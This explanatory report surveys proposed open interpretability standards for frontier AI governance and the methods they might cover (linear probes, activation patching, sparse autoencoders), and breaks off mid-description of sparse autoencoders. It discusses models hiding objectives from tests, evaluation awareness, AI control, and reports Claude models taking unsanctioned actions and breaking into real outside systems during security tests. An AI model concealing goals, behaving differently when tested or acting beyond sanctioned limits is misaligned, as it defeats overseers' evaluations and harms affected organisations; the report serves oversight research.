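# Shared Open Interpretability Standards and the Governance of Frontier AI

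## What is a shared, open interpretability standard?

Interpretability is the study of how an artificial intelligence (AI) model's internal computation produces its behaviour. An interpretability standard is an agreed, published specification for making, testing or reporting claims about what happens inside a model. Since 2024, researchers have proposed common standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. No such standard is known to be in force as of December 2026. Besides the proposals, there are a few trials, a lot of informal practice among researchers, and one formal international document on the broader subject of explaining AI systems.

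The word "frontier" has no settled definition. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief on state-backed AI safety bodies, uses it for highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that developers' own criteria still partly determine what it means when the European Union enforces its AI rules. A standard for frontier models would therefore have to state which models it covers.

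### What is inside a model

A language model stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, or parameters. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), explains that training repeatedly adjusts these weights so that the model predicts text more accurately. After training, the weights normally stay the same from one question to the next.

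Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from a particular input to its output, so they change with every question. The model first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers whose direction represents meaning and whose length represents how strongly the word expresses it. It then transforms those vectors in further steps to produce an answer. If the model were a spreadsheet, the weights would be the saved formulas and the activations would be the values in the intermediate cells, which change whenever a user types in a new figure.

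None of these numbers is labeled. ARI contrasts language models with WordNet, a 1995 database in which people defined by hand how words relate, so anyone can look up why "car" and "automobile" belong together. A language model learns such relationships from trillions of words and stores many of them in the same numbers. Its developers design the training process but do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that they almost never do.

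People often call such a model a "black box", a term that covers two different problems. A March 2025 draft from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguishes them (ISO/IEC, 2025). The draft calls a system a closed box if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box if its structure does not show in an intelligible way how it reaches decisions. A model is no longer a closed box to anyone who downloads its weights, but it is still an opaque one, because a list of millions of parameters does not by itself explain how the model reaches decisions. Only interpretability research can solve that problem.

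### Explaining a decision and explaining a mechanism

ARI gives the example of a healthcare chatbot that reassures a patient instead of flagging a serious symptom. An explanation of that one decision might score each phrase in the patient's message by how far it pushed the model towards reassurance. An explanation of the mechanism would describe how the model processes symptoms in general, which would show whether the same fault would affect other patients. Sharkey and colleagues assign these two kinds of explanation to separate lines of research and keep the name "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the mechanism. The ISO/IEC draft similarly distinguishes "local" explanations, which cover a single prediction, from "global" ones, which cover how the model makes predictions overall.

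One example of a mechanism comes from a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The model used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, rather than adding the numbers and carrying as a person might. Researchers worked this out only after the model had learned it. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

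Which explanation is useful depends on who needs it. A patient using a chatbot mostly wants to know about one reply. A regulator who wants to know whether a model has a hidden objective learns little from one reply, or even a thousand, because the question concerns inputs nobody has tried. EU law provides for both kinds of explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) notes that the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them and requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system".

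### What makes something a standard

Croatia's national standards body, HZN, gives the usual formal definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Researchers can share common practices without having such a document, and interpretability research is in roughly that position. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) points to good written advice on experiments, a public training curriculum called ARENA, and busy online forums. These teach newcomers how to do the work, but they do not give auditors a systematic way to check a finished study, and no rule requires researchers to follow the advice.

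Policy writers often use "standard" more loosely. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* uses it for any detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough, whether or not a standards body has codified it. Brundage adds that formal standards can matter little, since many technical standards are behind paywalls and few people read them.

Formal standards are voluntary by default. According to a handbook from ANSI (2022), the American standards institute, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade reserves the term "technical regulation" for mandatory requirements. But a voluntary standard can gain legal force when a law or regulation refers to it. The legislature writes a general duty, a technical body writes a detailed standard, and the regulation names that standard. Depending on the wording, companies must follow the standard,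 or following it counts as evidence that they have met the duty. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act in this way.

Standards can also gain force without legislation. Brundage lists purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance criteria and conditions on importing restricted hardware. If an insurer charged less to cover a model with a standard interpretability report, the model's developer would have a reason to produce one, even in a country with no AI law.

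### Four kinds of standard

The 2024 brief on AI safety institutes borrows a classification of standards by purpose: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing, and interfaces. Adapting this classification to interpretability gives four kinds of standard that could apply. The examples in the table are illustrations, not existing requirements.

| Kind | What it settles | Interpretability example |
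|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | What terms mean | Every developer uses one definition of "feature" |
| Reporting rules | What a developer discloses | A report lists the tests that found nothing as well as those that found something |
| Measurement methods | How to run and score a test | Auditors try each detector on a kind of text absent from its training data |
| Software interfaces | How tools connect to models | The same command retrieves activations from any company's model |

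Vocabulary is the most developed part of such a standard. In September 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explaining AI systems. It defines explainability as the property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, and it sorts the available methods into a taxonomy. According to its introduction, the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency", with "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" used for overlapping ideas. The word "feature" is also used inconsistently. In the March draft it means a measurable property of an object or event, such as a model takes as input, while researchers who study language models use it for a pattern in the activations that seems to represent a concept. Two audit reports on a model's features could therefore be about different things.

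Reporting rules are easy to draft, and several drafts exist. *Transparent AI* (2025) proposes a six-section template, from a model overview through the interpretability approach and evaluation results to compliance documents. ARI wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop a consistent format for companies to report what they understand of their models' internals. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME convention, which specifies the minimum that scientists must report about a gene-activity experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it. A reporting rule need not dictate how anyone does the work. For example, Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of developers' safety decisions, which would make those decisions visible without restricting them.

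Measurement methods are harder to standardize, because the standard has to dictate which techniques auditors use. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) names three candidates: linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations; activation patching, which swaps activations between inputs to see what changes; and comparisons of a model before and after training. The standard would also need to specify how results are scored, or two auditors using the same technique could get opposite answers. Lan and colleagues warn that with activation patching, switching between two reasonable ways of scoring the model's output can reverse the ranking of which components matter most. The science may also not be ready. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote in September that there were no settled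 methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

The main example of a software interface is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research system that lets scientists run their own analysis code inside a model's computation. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a template for a national standard. Such an interface specifies how an auditor accesses a model's activations, but not what to look for in them.

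The 2024 brief classifies "shared methods for interpretability" as interface standards and recommends that a globally inclusive body write them. That classification seems right for software like NDIF. But a method for testing claims about a model looks more like a measurement standard, and the brief would assign those to a smaller group of like-minded countries. The classification therefore affects who would write the standard.

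### Three meanings of "open"

"Open" may mean that anybody can read the standard. Formal standards are often not open in this sense. ISO/IEC charge 204 Swiss francs for TS 6254, and according to the 2024 brief, the two organisations depend on such sales for part of their funding.

"Open" may also describe who can take part in the drafting. At ISO and IEC, national delegations draft standards and vote on them. Lan and colleagues want something closer to Wikipedia, with forums where any researcher can propose a guideline, attach experimental evidence and contest what others have written. They argue that this would guard against an authority setting rules without disclosing its reasons. A standard can be open to read but not open in its drafting, for example if a company published a free specification that no outsider had helped to write.

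The third sense concerns the model. Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have released models with open weights, which anyone can download. This makes independent study much easier, but it does not produce agreement on method. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Both studies examined the network's internals, so lack of access did not cause the disagreement. A third study, in 2025, found that each was partly right and traced the conflict to differences in experimental method.

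Open methods can also be used on a secret model. Food laboratories can use a published test for lead on a sauce whose recipe is confidential, as long as they are given a sample. Bau and colleagues distinguish closed models, which outsiders can only query, "open-parameter" models, which outsiders can copy, and a third arrangement called "open-inference". Under open inference, a researcher writes analysis code to a public specification and sends it to the secure system that holds the weights. The code runs alongside the model, can examine and alter its computation, and returns the results to the researcher. The developer keeps the weights, monitors the use and limits how much data anyone can download. Bau directs NDIF, so the submission is partly an argument for his own system. It is also inconsistent about the security of the weights, saying in some places that the arrangement rules out copying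 and in another that it minimises the risk when combined with network security and monitoring.

Publishing an interpretability method does not by itself oblige a developer to give evaluators the model access they need to use it. Seth and Sankarapu observe that the techniques they favour need weights or activations, which independent evaluators do not get under current regulation.

Companies that promise "open" standards can mean different things by the word. In June 2026 OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write "open, modular specifications" that assessors can use to evaluate AI. In its announcement, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI does not offer model weights or mention interpretability.

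### Where the proposal came from

The 2024 brief mentions interpretability only as an example of something countries might standardise together. It reports that NIST, the US standards agency, had listed interpretability techniques among the topics needing more scientific groundwork before standardisation. In March 2025, Bau and colleagues made the first specific request in this line of work, asking the US government to set up an AI Interpretability and Control Standards Working Group within NIST. They argued for it largely on the grounds of economic competition with China.

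By 2026 the debate had moved to auditing. In May Seth and Sankarapu argued that tests of outputs cannot show that a model lacks a hidden objective, and proposed adding internal evidence to the access that developers already grant voluntarily. In June Lan and colleagues called for community guidelines, which they said nobody should adopt or trust until researchers had tested and refined them in practice. In August *Explanation Multiplicity* stated that "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion" and argued that explanations built from circuits, the sub-networks that researchers credit with a particular behaviour, do not yet meet that test.

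## What could regulators learn from a model's internals that behavioural tests miss?

Behavioural tests examine a model's outputs. Testers give the model benchmark questions and trial tasks, or try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). These tests are good at showing that a model can do something, since one success is enough. They are much worse at supporting a claim that the model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective.

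Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model concealing an objective during tests can leave the same record of outputs as one that never had it. A regulator who has only that record cannot tell which model produced it, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the argument exact. It multiplies the odds before the test by a likelihood ratio:

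odds after = odds before × P(result if there is a hidden objective) ÷ P(result if there is none)

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then behaves well on 1,000 test prompts. It would certainly do so if it had no hidden objective, or if it had one and concealed it perfectly. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the regulator should still think the chance is 5%, even if the model goes on to pass 10,000 prompts.

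A model might conceal a hidden objective imperfectly, in which case a clean test result is some evidence that it doesn't have one. If such a model had a 20% chance of giving itself away somewhere in the 1,000 prompts, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and the regulator's estimate would fall to about 4%. If the chance were 90%, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how likely a deceptive model is to slip, which the regulator can't learn from the result itself.

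Now suppose an auditor has a detector that reads the model's activations and raises an alarm for 90% of models with hidden objectives and 10% of models without them. If there is no alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, and the estimated probability that the model has a hidden objective falls from 5% to about 0.6%. If there is an alarm, the estimate rises to 32%. That is a good reason to investigate, though the model still probably has no hidden objective.

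The detector's error rates here are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Measuring them requires models known to have hidden objectives, and so far researchers have mostly had to build these themselves. If a model's internals also misled the detector, the likelihood ratio would return to 1. The case for internal evidence therefore depends on an empirical assumption that properties are harder to hide from a detector that reads a model's internals than from a test of its outputs.

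It is realistic to assume that a model can recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measures this with interpretability tools. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews transcripts of automated behavioural audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice it made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more.

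That figure does not show that the model was hiding anything. A model that thinks it is in a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because nothing seems to be at stake. cheema's post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, readers do not know how much to discount the audit results.

### Where behavioural evidence is enough

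Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to keep using behavioural tests. They sort safety claims into four types and say which kind of evidence each needs.

| Claim about the model | Is behavioural evidence sufficient? | Is internal evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or robustness stays within stated bounds | Yes | No |
| It has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| It has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
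| It does not deceive | No | Yes |

A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring model scores women lower because of their sex can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. This test is enough because the harm is in the outputs. Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed testing toolkit, is mostly limited to claims that output tests can support, and Seth and Sankarapu rate it the best match between claims and evidence that they found.

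The table leaves out the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which regulators care about a great deal. The paper's text treats narrow limits on capability as testable but puts limits on catastrophic capability among the hard cases. Such claims can be hard to establish even if the model conceals nothing. In an evaluation from June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. Better tests might fix that problem without any interpretability.

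The main reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that nobody has to rely on one test. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and it can combine test results with facts about training, monitoring and security. Aviation and medical regulators already use such arguments. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. Frontier models have no comparable limits yet.

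Combining pieces of evidence helps less when they can fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer offers four pieces of evidence, each of which halves the odds that a model has a hidden objective. If the four are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 16, and a 5% probability drops to about 0.3%. But if all four depend on the model being unable to recognise a test, and it can recognise one, they may all be worthless.

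Another kind of safety case avoids the absence claim. The developer assumes that the model might be misaligned, meaning that it might pursue aims the developer did not intend, and argues that the restrictions around it would prevent serious harm anyway. Researchers call this approach AI control. Seth and Sankarapu accept it as a complement to internal evidence because it answers a different question. It is probably the strongest alternative to interpretability for a regulator today. Its weakness is that the developer still has to show that the model lacks the ability to get around the restrictions.

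### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu also tried to measure how far official rules depend on claims that outsiders cannot check. They compiled 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. For each one, they compared the access required for the evidence it accepts with the access independent evaluators routinely have. They call the difference the audit gap.

The paper's scale of access has five levels, taken from research that Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarises. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only query the model. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents about the model. "Grey-box" access adds partial information about its internals, such as activations, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on secure hardware. "White-box" access, as the paper defines it, covers the full weights and the training process. The top level is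 for state bodies with legal powers of inspection. The paper defines evaluators' current access as what four organisations (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, which was mostly the ability to query models.

An entry is green if outsiders can already verify the claims, amber if they could do so under special access arrangements, and red if they would need access that nobody provides at scale. Sixteen of the 21 entries are amber and three are red. Singapore's entry is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. The red entries are California's SB-53, SB-1047 (an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed), and a group of articles in the EU AI Act that includes those on human oversight. The paper's text mentions four red entries, apparently because it counts SB-1047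 twice.

The colours do not quite follow the paper's own definition. Eight of the amber entries assume only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so by the definition they should be green. SB-53 is red even though the evidence it accepts consists of tests and documents. The colours seem to record whether the accepted evidence could establish the claims that Seth and Sankarapu think each instrument implies. That is a reasonable question, but the answer depends heavily on how one reads the instruments, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against their primary texts, relying on secondary sources for the rest.

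Seth and Sankarapu admit this limit. They also admit that the coding is partly a judgement about what verifiers ought to be able to obtain, and that they have no time series showing that the gap is widening. They list results that would change their minds within two or three years. One is evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. Another is a trial in which internal evidence separates aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones no better than good behavioural tests do.

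The inventory is decent evidence that official rules mostly accept tests and paperwork, which cannot settle a claim that a model lacks some property. It is much weaker evidence about how many of those rules require developers to make such a claim.

### Review before release

The developer usually decides whether to release a model and which outsiders may examine it beforehand. In September 2026, METR assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR could also query the model and read its visible reasoning for ten business days. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final version.

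All of this evidence is behavioural or documentary, and it leaves open whether the model recognised the tests and held back. Internal evidence could help answer that question. A reviewer who found that the model often treated the tasks as tests would put less weight on a low score.

Developers already use internal evidence in this way, as Anthropic's evaluation-awareness scores show, but outside reviewers mostly do not. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the UK AI Security Institute gets grey-box access to some models, but its reports do not typically include internal tests that others could reproduce. In 2024, Apollo Research described evaluations based on interpretability as "a core part" of its vision, but two years later Seth and Sankarapu classed its published work as behavioural.

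### Checking a developer's risk report

Some developers publish reports assessing how much danger their models pose. The developer decides what to do about the risk, while an outside reviewer gives an opinion on whether the evidence supports the report's conclusion. Evidence from the model's internals could help the reviewer check the report's claims about what the model is like when nobody is testing it.

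Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes several claims of this kind, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic offers four lines of support for this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of the models' actual training, and an assessment of the models' alignment. Anthropic judges that two of these support "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", so the "very unlikely" conclusion comes from combining them.

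The four might not be independent. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". If it is, the assessment of the current models is less reassuring, and so is the experience with earlier models, to the extent that Anthropic judged them by similar tests.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the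 public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during the publication process.

The reviewers agreed because the model's capabilities were limited, but that argument works only while capabilities stay limited. Once a model can do catastrophic harm, a reviewer has to judge whether it would, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that part of the case inadequate. A reviewer with access to the weights could have run independent tests on the model's internals, though it is less clear whether those tests would have settled anything.

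METR's other reviews also show conclusions that go beyond the evidence given for them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it. For example, a staff survey had a small sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

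Anthropic has since given METR much more access, but the results are still debatable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Neither document directly tests interpretability, since both concern the automation of research, but they suggest that access alone will not produce agreement on what the evidence means.

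Cotra argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or refute, so outsiders should first try to produce and publish more evidence, as scientists do with an open question. On this view, a regulator would get more from evidence about a model's internals by funding open-ended investigations than by asking auditors to check the claims in a risk report.

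### Investigating incidents

After a model causes harm, investigators want to know what it did and why. The developer usually leads the inquiry because it holds the records, but an outside body may run its own. In nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report from the institute.

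Finding out what a model did is behavioural work, and it can involve searching hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth turned up in relevant transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further incidents as severe. No interpretability method could replace this step, because an investigator has to find the right transcript before examining what happened inside the model.

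Internal evidence would be more useful for the second question. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that believed it was in a simulation might have taken many of the same actions. If a probe could read from the activations whether the model was treating the target as real when it attacked, investigators could distinguish a mistaken model from a reckless one. A developer would fix a mistaken model by giving it better information about its surroundings, and a reckless one by changing how it is trained.

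Investigators could examine a model's activations after an incident. Activations follow from the weights and the input, so anyone with the full transcript and the exact version of the model can recompute them, apart from small numerical differences. This requires the developer to have kept both, and for now an outside investigator would also need the developer's consent.

### Monitoring after updates

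A developer can retrain a model or replace it with a new version after outsiders have assessed it, so a regulator would have to decide how large a change calls for a new assessment. Repeating the old behavioural tests shows whether the outputs have changed. Comparing the model's internals before and after the change could show whether it still produces the same outputs in the same way. For instance, a model might still refuse dangerous requests but rely on a different, more fragile mechanism.

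In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose that certification bodies run the same standard tests on each version of a model. The tests would alter parts of the model's computation to check that those parts still play the same role. Two of the three also wrote the audit gap paper. Apollo Research has asked for outside scrutiny to begin earlier, and in July 2026 it called for third-party assessments of training runs to become a standard part of AI safety.

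Anthropic's evaluation-awareness scores come close to monitoring of this kind. The share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. A rise like that would give a regulator reason to trust the newest model's test results less than those of the model before it. But Anthropic produces the scores itself, and they are comparable only if the audit scenarios, tools and judge stay the same from one model to the next, which a common measurement standard could require.

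### Certification, insurance and procurement

Private bodies can also demand evidence about a model, and Sengupta and colleagues suggest how certifiers, insurers and buyers could each use evidence from its internals. Certifiers would reproduce tests of the mechanisms behind a safety claim to decide whether the model meets a specification. Insurers would examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are and check for known patterns of deception to decide whether to cover the model and at what price. Buyers would write contracts that require suppliers to trace important decisions to parts of the model.

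These are proposals, and Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary tools, training and institutions do not exist at scale. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive explanation of a model's internals fails under scrutiny. A certificate based on such an explanation could be worse than none, because it might lead buyers to relax other precautions.

Insurance looks like the hardest of the three. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often models with a particular internal weakness go on to cause losses, and *Interpretability as Alignment* gives no such figures. Procurement is easier to start because a large buyer, such as a government, can write a requirement into a contract without waiting for industry-wide agreement. The buyer would still need someone competent to check the answers it receives.

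### Agreements between states

Governments that agree to limit AI development will want to know whether the others are complying. Seth and Sankarapu compare their approach with a 2025 proposal by Baker and colleagues to verify such agreements through six layers, including hardware security, site inspections and records of computing power. Those layers mainly concern the infrastructure used to build models. They could help show whether a country had trained a larger model than it had agreed to, but would reveal little about the model itself.

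Whether internal evidence is necessary therefore depends on what the governments promise. If they agree to cap the computing power used in training, inspectors can count chips and check records without understanding any model. A promise not to deploy models with hidden objectives is an absence claim, so the governments would face the same problem as a domestic regulator. They would also have to persuade a rival state to let foreign inspectors examine the internals of its most valuable models.

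## How do the methods that might be standardised work?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most interpretability methods read it or change it at some layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main kinds of work that the layers do: attention moves information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information held at a single token. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to be output.

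Sharkey and colleagues divide the methods into two families. Concept-based methods start with a concept, such as deception, and look for it inside the model, so an auditor can find only what somebody thought to look for. Reverse engineering breaks the model into parts and then tries to work out what each part does. It can reveal things nobody expected, but it may also produce nothing relevant to the auditor's question.

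### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for a concept chosen in advance. Researchers collect texts and label each one 1 if it shows the concept and 0 if it does not. They run the texts through the model, save the activations from one layer, and fit a logistic classifier:

probability = σ(w · x + b), where σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list with one coefficient for each number in x, and b is a constant. The expression w · x multiplies each activation by its coefficient and adds up the results. The function σ converts that sum plus b into a probability between 0 and 1. In an invented example, if the activation is (1.5, 0.5), the coefficients are (2, −1) and the constant is −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ turns into 0.82. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

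Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The penalty for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. If the probe gives a probability of 0.82 that a text is deceptive, the penalty is 0.20 if the text is deceptive and 1.70 if it is not, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

A text contains many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest rule is to average them, but a short harmful passage in a long document may then raise the average too little to be detected. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On long prompts, using only the highest-scoring tokens worked better than averaging. Their findings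 informed the probes that Google runs in public versions of Gemini.

Researchers have to test a probe on texts it was not trained on. Kramár and colleagues used separate sets of prompts to train the probe, to choose the score at which it raises an alarm, and to measure its errors. The final test also included kinds of prompt missing from the training data, such as very long ones. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes a more systematic version, in which researchers train the probe on 28 of 29 datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have left out each dataset once.

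Results are usually summarised by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive texts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest texts scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a deceptive text with an honest one. The deceptive texts at 0.9 and 0.7 score above all four honest texts, which accounts for eight pairs. The one at 0.4 scores above three honest texts and below the one at 0.6. The deceptive text therefore has the higher score in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

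AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. If the probe flags texts that score above 0.5, it catches two of the three deceptive texts and wrongly flags one honest text. If every score were half as large, the AUROC would still be 0.92, but the probe would miss all three deceptive texts. *Latent Undertow* therefore reports results at a fixed threshold alongside AUROC, and an interpretability standard would probably need to require both.

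Another check replaces w with a random direction. In experiments on six models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that random directions had an AUROC of about 0.5, the same as guessing. The trained probes' higher scores therefore depended on the direction they had learned.

A successful probe is evidence that the activations contain information about the concept in a form that a simple formula can extract, but it does not show that the model uses this information. A probe for deception might instead have learned to detect a hostile tone, if the deceptive texts in its training data were hostile. Lan and colleagues advise auditors to follow a probe with an experiment that changes the activations.

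To use a probe, an auditor needs labelled examples and permission to read activations. Running it takes very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues' best probes were about as accurate as classifiers built from full language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a component of a model affects its output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activations with those saved from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that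 component carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

Often the patch moves the model's output only part of the way from one answer to the other. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring this with the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The logits in this table are invented.

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
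| Clean | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Corrupted | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Patched | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The patching score compares the three differences:

score = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) ÷ (6 − (−4)) = 0.6

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Here, patching the component moved the output 60% of the way from Rome to Paris. The researcher then repeats the patched run for each component of interest, so testing 1,000 components takes 1,002 runs.

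The scores need not add up to 1, because they don't measure each component's share of the total effect. The activations that the researcher saves from a late component in the clean run already reflect what earlier components did with the words "Eiffel Tower". A late component can therefore score close to 1 even if earlier ones did most of the computation.

The result also depends on the direction of copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If a model needs both components A and B to answer correctly, restoring A alone does not restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component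 is enough, restoring one restores the answer, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. An auditor who copied in only one direction could therefore miss both components.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Changing "The Colosseum is in" to "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates those that deal with the language. Unlike a probe, patching supports a causal claim, but only about the kinds of prompt that the researcher tried. It also requires more access than a probe, since the auditor must be able to overwrite activations as well as read them.

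### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to list the concepts in a model's activations without choosing them first. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to find these concepts by looking at single neurons. Sharkey and colleagues describe a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of them at once.

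The autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of the larger one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version, which in simplified notation is:

encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry gives the strength of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's strength by its direction, which is a column of D, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation as x̂. Training sets the values of E, D, b and c.

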